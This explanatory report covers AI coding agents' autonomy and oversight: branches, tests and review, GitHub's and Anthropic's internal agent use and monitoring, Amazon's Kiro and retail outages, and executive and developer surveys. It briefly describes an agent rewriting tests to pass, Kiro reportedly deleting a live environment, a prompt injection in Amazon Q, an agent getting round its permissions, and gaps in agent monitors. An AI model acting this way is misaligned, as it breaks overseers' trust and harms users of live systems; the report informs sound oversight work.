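Technology companies have given agents more freedom in programming than banks or drug makers allow in their own work, partly because a software company can usually restore the previous version of a program within minutes, while a drug company can't undo a contaminated injection. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. This freedom is safest while the agent works on a copy of the code. Amazon had outages in its live systems in December 2025 and March 2026, and the company and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame.

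### Why software suits agents

Programmers often make mistakes, so software companies developed ways to limit the harm long before they had agents. A company keeps its code in a repository, which stores every earlier version of each file. A programmer or agent changes the code on a branch, which is a separate copy. Customers don't use the branch, so an agent that ruins it wastes only some computing time.

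The agent can also find many of its own mistakes there. Programmers write automatic tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. A test for a shopping basket might add two $10 items and fail unless the total is $20. A large program can have thousands of tests, and a server can often run them in minutes. If one fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. No comparable test can detect a misleading paragraph from Novo Nordisk's report software, so an employee has to read it.

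Tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. An agent told to make a failing test pass may also take a shortcut, such as rewriting the test, so a company may want to stop it from editing existing tests.

Before a change is merged into the shared code, a reviewer can see every line the agent added or removed in the repository, whereas a Qualified Person who reads an agent's summary of a batch can't see what the summary leaves out. Working out how those lines will affect the rest of the program is harder than seeing what changed.

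If a fault gets through anyway, engineers can reinstall the previous version, but this doesn't recall emails the faulty version sent or recover sales lost while the website was down. They can restore deleted data only if there is a backup. An agent that acts directly on a live system, for example by changing a server's settings, may also bypass the branch, the tests and the review. These protections come more from engineers' procedures than from the tools, which may be part of why Goldman Sachs now reserves coding agents largely for engineers.

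### One change from task to live system

In this invented example, an online shop tells customers in Hawaii that their parcels will arrive a day later than they really will. The table shows the repair from the first report to the live website.

| Step | What happens | Where a person may be required |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An employee describes the fault and assigns it to an agent | A person chooses the task and the agent's permissions |
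| Plan | The agent finds that the program uses New York time everywhere and proposes a fix | An engineer may have to approve the plan |
| Writing | The agent edits the code on its own branch and adds a test with a Hawaiian address | Usually nobody, though some tools ask before each edit or command |
| Testing | A server runs all the tests, and the agent repairs what fails | Nobody, unless an old test has to change |
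| Review | The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the shared code | An engineer reads and approves it, perhaps after a second model has looked for faults |
| Merging | The repository adds the changes to the shared code | An engineer may have to confirm |
| Deployment | Software installs the new version, first for 1% of customers | A senior engineer may have to approve changes to critical systems |
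| Watching | Software compares error rates and restores the old version if they rise | An engineer on call can step in |

A company could remove the person from every step after the first. It could also require people at several steps and still get little protection if each assumes that someone else has read the code. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. Of those developers, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the repository's history). Some of those who didn't may have been relying on the later review.

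The review is an enforced limit only if the agent has no permission to merge its own work. If the agent uses the account of an engineer who can merge code alone, it has instructions to wait for review but can merge without it.

### GitHub rewrites the software behind its agent

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts other people's code, released its Copilot coding agent in May 2025. In *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent*, a discussion that year on the forum Hacker News, a reader quoted the developers' remark that the agent was already the fifth-largest contributor to the repository where they were building it. The reader asked what would stop it from loosening its own limits. GitHub's Tim Rogers replied that the agent does only work a developer has assigned and can't write anywhere on GitHub except to its own branch. All its code has to go through a pull request before anyone can merge it.

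This stops the agent from changing its limits on its own, but a reviewer could still approve a change that loosens them, particularly if that change is among hundreds of harmless lines. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a particular engineer to approve any change to the files that set permissions.

Microsoft has tried the agent on dotnet/runtime, the code underneath its .NET programming platform. Its millions of lines include the compiler and the software that manages memory. A fault there could affect any program that runs on .NET, so careful review matters more than for the delivery dates in the example.

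In 2026, GitHub used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs the Copilot agent. Engineer's Codex reported in November, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code and took about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

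That comes to 15 cents a line, excluding salaries, and roughly 7,500 lines a day, including weekends. This is far more than one engineer can read closely, so software or the rest of the team must have done much of the checking.

A rewrite is unusually easy to check automatically because engineers can give the old and new programs the same input and investigate any difference in the output. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, also helps by rejecting many common memory errors. But comparing the two versions treats the old program's bugs as correct and covers only the inputs engineers try. GitHub's figures for size, time and cost don't show how many faults the new version has.

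Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, finished a similar job even faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), he described moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Gergely Orosz writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner, US export controls had made Fable, the model used for the rewrite, unavailable. A company that relies on a single model for its programming could have its work interrupted in the same way, and would then need people who still understand the code.

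### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic gave its figure of more than 90% in the prospectus for its initial public offering. The share was 80% in June, when The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also reported that the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

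Both figures in the prospectus come from Anthropic's internal records, and the company warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a single change or a set of changes. If Claude generates one 9,000-line file while an engineer makes 20 repairs of 50 lines each, Claude has written 90% of the lines but made only about 5% of the changes. It is also unclear how much of Claude's code goes into use without an engineer rewriting part of it. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the figure also helps advertise its product.

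The growth in volume matters more for human oversight. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times that would be 4,500 lines, which would take nine hours to read at 500 lines an hour and leave no time to direct the agents. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but it also uses Claude to review code. At this volume, people probably read some changes closely and rely on tests and other models for the rest.

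Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which is a different kind of measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed regularly measuring how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic got the 26% by having its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

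In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without a person.

The 26% and 90% figures are compatible. If a researcher decides on an experiment and tells Claude step by step how to program it, Claude may write all the code without leading the work. Anthropic tested a separate skill, choosing the next experiment, by comparing Claude's choices with those of researchers at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

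The rating method has a weakness, because a model that misjudges its own work may also misjudge the records of that work. A chat message such as "Claude fixed the training run" also doesn't show how much help Claude needed. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but outsiders can't tell whether the true figure for August was 20% or 35%.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the 45-fold rise in code because the periods differ, but the gap suggests that much of the extra code adds little to the pace of research. Sam McCandlish,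 an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid helping others go faster, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

### Watching 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform, almost six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. People could not approve every action of so many agents, so software screens each action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000 in total.

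A second system reviews agents' work afterwards, which could reveal a problem that develops gradually across several agents. Mint reports that the system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent, or roughly one in 2,000, reach a person. This can work if the software ranks the cases well, but a person would probably never see misbehaviour that looks routine. The number of blocked decisions doesn't show how well the screening works, because it includes any false alarms and leaves out harmful actions that the software allowed.

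Such systems need outside testing, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in the one OpenAI uses to monitor its own internal agents.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of its most advanced) for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more capable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, and described it as an experiment. Because the wait is a company policy, Anthropic decides when the 14 days begin and which projects count as capabilities research. Some work could be classified either way. A better tool for finding faults in training code, for example, helps both safety researchers and the people building the next model.

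The delay gives staff time to find dangerous behaviour before the model helps build its successor. It would help less with a fault that appears only after months of use.

### The December outage at Amazon's cloud business

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, what they are spending, stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make certain changes, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper had reported in February, citing unnamed sources, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup in which Cost Explorer ran.

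Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also called AI's involvement a coincidence. TechTarget noted that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

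The two accounts could both be true. An engineer with overly broad permissions could have started Kiro, which then worked with the same permissions and chose a drastic repair that nothing blocked. In that case, the deletion happened because Kiro chose it and the faulty permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have made the same choice. The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weaker than evidence that they are equally common.

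Amazon added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. So if Kiro did delete the environment, either somebody approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding it, or somebody had given Kiro permission to act without asking. Only the first would be a failure of human approval, and Amazon's statement is consistent with both.

Singapore's rule of thumb is that employees should not give an agent more access than they have themselves. Following it would not have prevented the deletion, because the engineer already had too much access. Giving Kiro its own account, without permission to delete live environments, would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the engineer's role allowed.

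The Financial Times reported at least two incidents at AWS involving AI coding tools, but Amazon also disputes the account of the second. It first told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something failed in an internal system that Amazon doesn't count as part of AWS.

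Amazon had an earlier permission problem with another of its coding tools, Amazon Q. In 2025, the tool's extension for a popular code editor turned out to contain malicious instructions for the AI (a prompt injection). AWS traced this to an access token, a kind of digital key, with overly broad permissions.

After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. The new rule is sensible because it covers this dangerous permission whether a person or an AI agent uses it.

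### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's shop had four incidents of the highest severity in one week in March 2026. In one, customers could not check out, see their account details or view prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty software deployment.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that was normally optional. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" whose features included "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note also listed new uses of generative AI, for which the company had not fully established safeguards, as a contributing factor. Roytburg, citing the newspaper's comparison of two versions of the note, reports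 that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

Amazon says the meeting was routine, the incidents were unrelated, and none of them involved code written by AI. It says only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

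Amazon also calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI" in its statement, which is hard to accept if the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. The old wiki page might have misled the engineer without any AI, but the tool probably made it easier to miss how old the page was. The incident also shows that an agent with read-only permissions may still contribute to an outage if the person it advises can change a live system.

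Amazon's denial about code doesn't contradict everything in the note, because "AI-assisted" and "AI-written" mean different things. The note also covered several months, while the denial covered only one week's incidents, so AI tools may have played a part in earlier incidents that the denial doesn't address. Some engineers blamed job cuts, which they told the Financial Times had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes that too.

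The sharpest conflict is over what engineers had to do next:

| Reported change | Evidence for it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access at AWS | Amazon's February statement | Confirmed |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers in retail | Briefing note seen by the Financial Times | Denied |
| "Controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop | Internal documents seen by CNBC, as Roytburg reports | Denies any new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools |
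| Updated internal guidance in retail | Amazon's March statement | Confirmed |

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a slightly narrower denial, about sign-off on "every" such change. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or the rule may have applied only to some systems. The note is good evidence that a senior executive wanted the rule, but given Amazon's denial, it isn't safe to assume the company ever enforced it.

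A senior sign-off might not have prevented the wiki incident. The engineer would have had to report the change as AI-assisted, even though the AI had supplied only advice and no code, and the senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date. Limiting how far any single change can spread would have helped even if both engineers missed the error, and Amazon's own explanation points to the lack of such a limit.

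By November 2026, Amazon was giving agents more work. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI the engineers use. An AWS team called Velocity Labs had also taken an open-source AI model from first idea to release in under a week.

The same month, Amazon announced AWS Emulator, which imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer so that the developer can test a program without touching the real services. Thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of it, according to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026). Writing an emulator is a much safer job for agents than repairing a live service, because Amazon can check the emulator's answers against those of the real AWS, and a mistake is more likely to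 spoil a developer's test than to take down a service that customers are using.

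## How much autonomy companies grant: surveys and usage data

Goldman Sachs, BNY, Novo Nordisk and Amazon are all very large, and the public knows about their agents because the companies or their suppliers wanted publicity or because something went wrong, so they are not a random sample of the companies that use agents. Surveys of developers and executives suggest that most other companies also have people approve or check much of what agents do. Usage data show coding agents working with much more freedom, though part of the difference arises because the surveys and the usage data measure different things.

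### What developers report

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their output.

Both percentages come from subsets of the 306 respondents, because the researchers kept only the 86 systems in production or pilot use and let people skip questions. Sixty answered the question about steps, so the 68% is about 41 systems, 28 of which had to stop after four steps or fewer. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% is 23 systems. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

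The question about steps measured how many an agent can take before it needs input from its user, but not what the agent is allowed to do. For example, an agent needs only three steps to open an invoice, look up the supplier's bank account and pay.

On the evaluation question, developers could tick several methods that gave them confidence in the quality of the output. The human methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, so a tick could mean that an employee approves every action or that experts tested the agent once before launch. About half the respondents also ticked methods in which a model checks the output. The answers show that people help evaluate most of these agents, but not that people are the main check.

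The interviews show the limits more clearly. In 16 of the 20 cases, the team had set the main sequence of steps in advance. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works alone within each step but can't change the order. By the stricter definitions, this is closer to a workflow than to an agent, much like Novo's report software.

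Six teams allowed their agents only to read. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used sandboxes, isolated environments in which an agent can't damage anything real. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with automatic checks on the result.

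The researchers recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, a meetup for people who run agents, and professional networks. These channels reach enthusiasts, who may grant agents more freedom than most companies would. But a company with careless controls is less likely to let its engineers talk to researchers, so the sample could lean either way. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

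The study is also a year old, and much more capable models have since replaced those its interviewees used, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Developers limited the number of steps partly because the tasks were complex and the agents' planning was unpredictable. Better models weaken both reasons, but they help less with slow feedback, another problem. Whichever model it uses, the insurance team learns that its agent was wrong only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late.

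When the researchers added prototypes and research projects to the deployed systems, the typical number of steps rose. They conclude that companies reduce autonomy as an agent moves into real use. That is plausible, but the survey compared different systems at one time and followed none of them from prototype to launch.

### What executives report

Executive surveys from 2026 produced very different figures for how much autonomy companies grant AI, mostly because their questions differed. In one, 10% of companies let agents decide without approval, while in another, more than half let AI act without routine review.

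For *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) surveyed 505 decision-makers at some of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The research firm HFS carried out the study with the Indian IT company Infosys. According to the report, 60% of the companies use even their most advanced agents for "simple, rules-based tasks", but this is the report's own label for two survey answers combined. Of the respondents, 29% said the agent executes one task, such as sending a reminder. Another 31% said it handles "multi-step logic", such as processing an invoice and routing it to someone for approval, and an agent like that could do a lot of useful work.

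Respondents to the same survey were also asked about agents' access to sensitive data, which is closer to a question about permissions. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access. Another 53% allowed access only under clear rules for particular uses, and the rest were more restrictive.

HFS also worked with Genpact, another company that sells AI services, on Daher, Gupta and colleagues' *Autonomy requires trust in AI* (2026), which surveyed 545 senior executives. Of these, 22% said their organisations were comfortable granting agents broad autonomy. Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* reports that nearly 80% of organisations ran agents in supervised modes, with people keeping final approval over most actions. These findings agree with the Infosys survey, but HFS ran both surveys, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

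The 10% comes from TCS (2026), a survey of 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries by Tata Consultancy Services, also an Indian IT company. It is the share of companies that let agents carry out decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". A company whose agent issues refunds without approval, but only in customer service, would not count. TCS's headline omits the condition about multiple functions or business areas and replaces "approval" with "oversight", although a company can drop approval and still have people monitor the agent. Gadgets Magazine's *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (2026) also omits the condition.

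PYMNTS asked finance chiefs at companies using or piloting agents how much access to their systems they would grant. Of those surveyed, 43% would accept moderate access with human approval, and none would allow full access. What they would accept may differ from what their companies already allow. PYMNTS gives no sample size with the figures, and a result of zero means little without one. If 50 people had answered, the true share who would allow full access could still be about 6%.

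The highest figures come from a survey for Avanade, an IT services company that Accenture and Microsoft founded. The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed 3,600 decision-makers in August and September 2026, all at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 54% said their generative AI tools could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval, and 59% said the same of their chatbots and virtual agents.

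The 54% includes the 19% of respondents who said generative AI completed defined processes from start to finish without routine approval, according to The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*. The remaining 35% or so gave it more limited autonomy. Another 29% of respondents required explicit approval before the AI acted. Indian companies were more permissive than average, with 28% letting it complete whole processes.

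Avanade also asked about predictive models and conventional automation, neither of which needs a language model, and got 56% for each. A bank's fraud filter, for example, blocks suspicious cards without approval, and banks used such filters long before they had agents.

A hypothetical online retailer shows how much the wording matters. Its only AI systems are two agents. One refunds customers up to $50 without approval. The other drafts orders to suppliers, and a buyer approves each order.

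| Survey | What the percentage counts | Does the retailer count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys | The most advanced agent executes one task or handles multi-step logic | Probably | 60% |
| Genpact | Agents run in supervised modes | Yes for orders, no for refunds | Nearly 80% |
| TCS | Agents decide without approval in several functions | No | 10% |
| PYMNTS | The finance chief would grant full access | Probably not | 0% |
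| Avanade | Generative AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes without approval | Yes | 54% |

The retailer could answer every question honestly and appear cautious in the TCS survey but permissive in Avanade's.

Infosys, Genpact, TCS and Avanade all sell services that help companies introduce AI. Almost any result can support a sale, since low autonomy suggests that clients need help to expand, and high autonomy with weak controls suggests that they need help with governance. Infosys used its announcement of the survey to promote its Topaz AI services as a way to achieve "governed autonomy". This is a reason to trust the answers to specific questions more than the reports' labels for them, though the percentages could still be accurate.

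### What people let a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. Part of the study covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Anthropic measured autonomy in turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The figure then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was because many new users had joined and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

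Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner with the same freedom. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were coming to trust the agent with harder work, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in the second conclusion.

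Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action, but users could turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Selection may also play a part, because people who distrust the agent may give up before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the data. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In about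 a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, but in 17% Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Companies can't rely on this as they can on restricted permissions, because it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

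The other part of the study covers agents that Anthropic's customers have built on its models. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls and estimates that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

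Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that they sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so it treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer has someone review the agent's work later in another system, or tell whether every action was real. Some of the riskiest actions looked like security tests.

The 0.8% is the share of tool calls that are irreversible. The share of jobs with an irreversible result can be much higher. Suppose an agent reads 124 pages of a customer's file, using one tool call per page, and then emails the customer a refusal. Only one of its 125 calls, or 0.8%, is irreversible, but if it ends every job with such an email, all of its jobs have an irreversible result.

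People were less involved in difficult work. Some human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, large companies on its Enterprise plan still had to switch the mode on, to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them within about a month.

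The February approval rates therefore describe an older arrangement, in which new users got permission prompts unless they chose to give them up. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests under that arrangement. Willison prefers auto mode to constant permission requests, which he thinks tire people out without making them safer.

### Why the sources disagree

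Many respondents may not agree on what an agent is. In the Infosys survey, only 54% of executives said their teams had a shared understanding of "agentic AI". ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 13% of leaders could easily tell an agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot. ChapsVision sells AI software and benefits if buyers think its rivals' agents aren't real, but the confusion is believable. Even Anthropic uses two definitions. Its 2026 study counts any AI system with tools that let it act, including many of the fixed workflows that its 2024 developer guide excludes.

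Executives also describe their companies' rules, which employees don't always follow. In Avanade's survey, 45% of decision-makers believed their people used AI output without checking it, 32% believed staff used AI in ways the compliance team would not approve of, and 31% reported unapproved tools. These figures may miss tools that staff hide from managers. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications.

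A rule that agents need authorisation can fail without anyone deliberately breaking it. Amazon's coding agent was supposed to ask before acting, but the engineer involved in the December outage had broader permissions than the company expected. An Amazon executive could still truthfully have said in a survey that agents needed authorisation. Avanade found that 25% of companies that had quickly introduced AI reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

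Anthropic's data still don't prove the executives wrong. Claude Code's users include hobbyists and freelancers who have no employer's rules to follow, and the surveyed companies may not use Claude. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare the written rules of a group of companies with their agents' audit logs.

Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage sample were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Coding agents repeatedly read files, edit them and run tests, so a single job can produce hundreds of calls. Executive surveys, by contrast, count each respondent once, regardless of how much the company's agents do.

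In a hypothetical group of ten companies, nine each have one office agent that makes 20 calls a day and needs approval for every call. The tenth has one coding agent that makes 1,820 calls a day without approval. A survey of executives would find that 10% of the companies let an agent act alone, while usage data would show that 91% of calls happen without approval. Both figures are correct, but the survey is more useful for learning what a typical company allows, and the usage data for learning how much agents do unsupervised.

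### How typical the named companies are

Large companies are well ahead of smaller ones in using agents. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports a McKinsey survey from August 2026 in which about 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue had scaled up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share rose by only one percentage point, to 22%. NDTV also gives a figure of nearly 45% for all companies, which probably counts something broader, since it is higher than the share for either group.

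McKinsey's percentages measure how widely companies use agents, and a company can use more agents while giving each one less autonomy. Several US banks tightened their agents' permissions in the same year. None of the executive surveys included a question about recent cuts to permissions, so it is unclear whether other industries have done the same.

BNY and Novo have a person review the result, which is consistent with what most developers and executives report. BNY has deployed its agents more widely than most companies, since only 16% of those in the Infosys survey had even one agent that worked across the whole organisation. Anthropic is further from the norm because software does most of the supervision of its internal agents.

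The named companies may also have better controls than most. In Avanade's survey, 70% of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 90% of those with between $500 million and $5 billion. BNY can afford several review boards, but at a company a hundredth of its size, the same employee may build the agent, set its permissions and check its work.

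## Whether human checks catch an agent's mistakes

Most of the companies in these surveys rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes, which is harder when an early mistake shapes everything the agent does next. Mukherjee's *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (2026), published by BioPharma Dive in September, opens with a chemistry agent asked whether a compound had known side effects on the hepatobiliary system (the liver, gallbladder and bile ducts). The case almost certainly comes from *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which printed the same question with the agent's steps. The agent answered yes, but the correct answer was no.

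### A stray label in a chemistry question

The agent received the compound as a SMILES string, a line of letters and symbols that represents a molecule's structure. It chose the right tool, a program that predicts side effects, but put the label "SMILES:" in front of the string. The program rejected the input as invalid. The agent then tried to tidy the string with another tool but left the label in and got the same error.

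The agent wrongly concluded that the string itself was faulty, so it gave up on the specialised programs and asked a general advice tool about compounds with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The tool returned a long analysis that recommended monitoring the liver, and the agent answered yes on that basis. Its query no longer described the compound in the question, which has no isothiazolone ring.

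A reviewer who saw only the final answer would have had little reason to doubt it, but the steps contained two identical error messages. A line of code that removes the label, or stops the agent after the same error twice, would have taken less effort than reviewing either the answer or the steps.

Yu and colleagues gave their agent 29 tools and tested it with two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 specialised problems and 386 exam questions. The tools helped with specialised work, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on side-effect questions from 44% to 70%. But on 70 high school and college questions, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71% with the tools.

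A chemist and two doctoral students then classified the GPT-4o agent's errors. They found 102 in the specialised problems, and more than 99% came from tools that failed or returned wrong results. The stray label illustrates how an error spreads, but it was probably the only mistake of its kind, since at most one of the 102 errors had another cause.

Most of the agent's 64 errors on the high school and college questions were reasoning errors, and all of the reasoning errors were slips in the middle of an otherwise sound method. In one question, the agent had to work out what would be left after rubidium reacted with bromine. It calculated that the reaction needed 0.00585 moles of bromine and that 0.0063 were available, but then concluded that the bromine would run out. A reviewer who followed the numbers would notice the mistake, but one who only checked that the agent had used the right method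 would not.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but their remaining errors can be hard to see. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces a test of 99 medicinal chemistry problems, on which GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. *Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models as chemistry agents and found that their most common error in identifying a substance was to give the right molecular formula but the wrong isomer (the same atoms in a different arrangement), which a reviewer who only counted atoms would miss.

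### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, then a run of *n* steps is error-free with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step run has a 0.99⁵⁰ chance of being error-free, or about 0.61. Roughly four runs in ten contain a mistake.

If someone checks every step and corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%. The chance of finishing 50 steps with no uncorrected errors rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. If a less attentive checker corrects only 30% of the errors, that chance is about 70%.

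Mistakes are harder to catch in a single review at the end than in a review of each step, because the reviewer has to find one bad step among fifty, and the later steps may all be consistent with it. If the reviewer still found and repaired 80% of the faulty runs, about 92% of all runs would come out right, which is as good as the result of fifty separate reviews.

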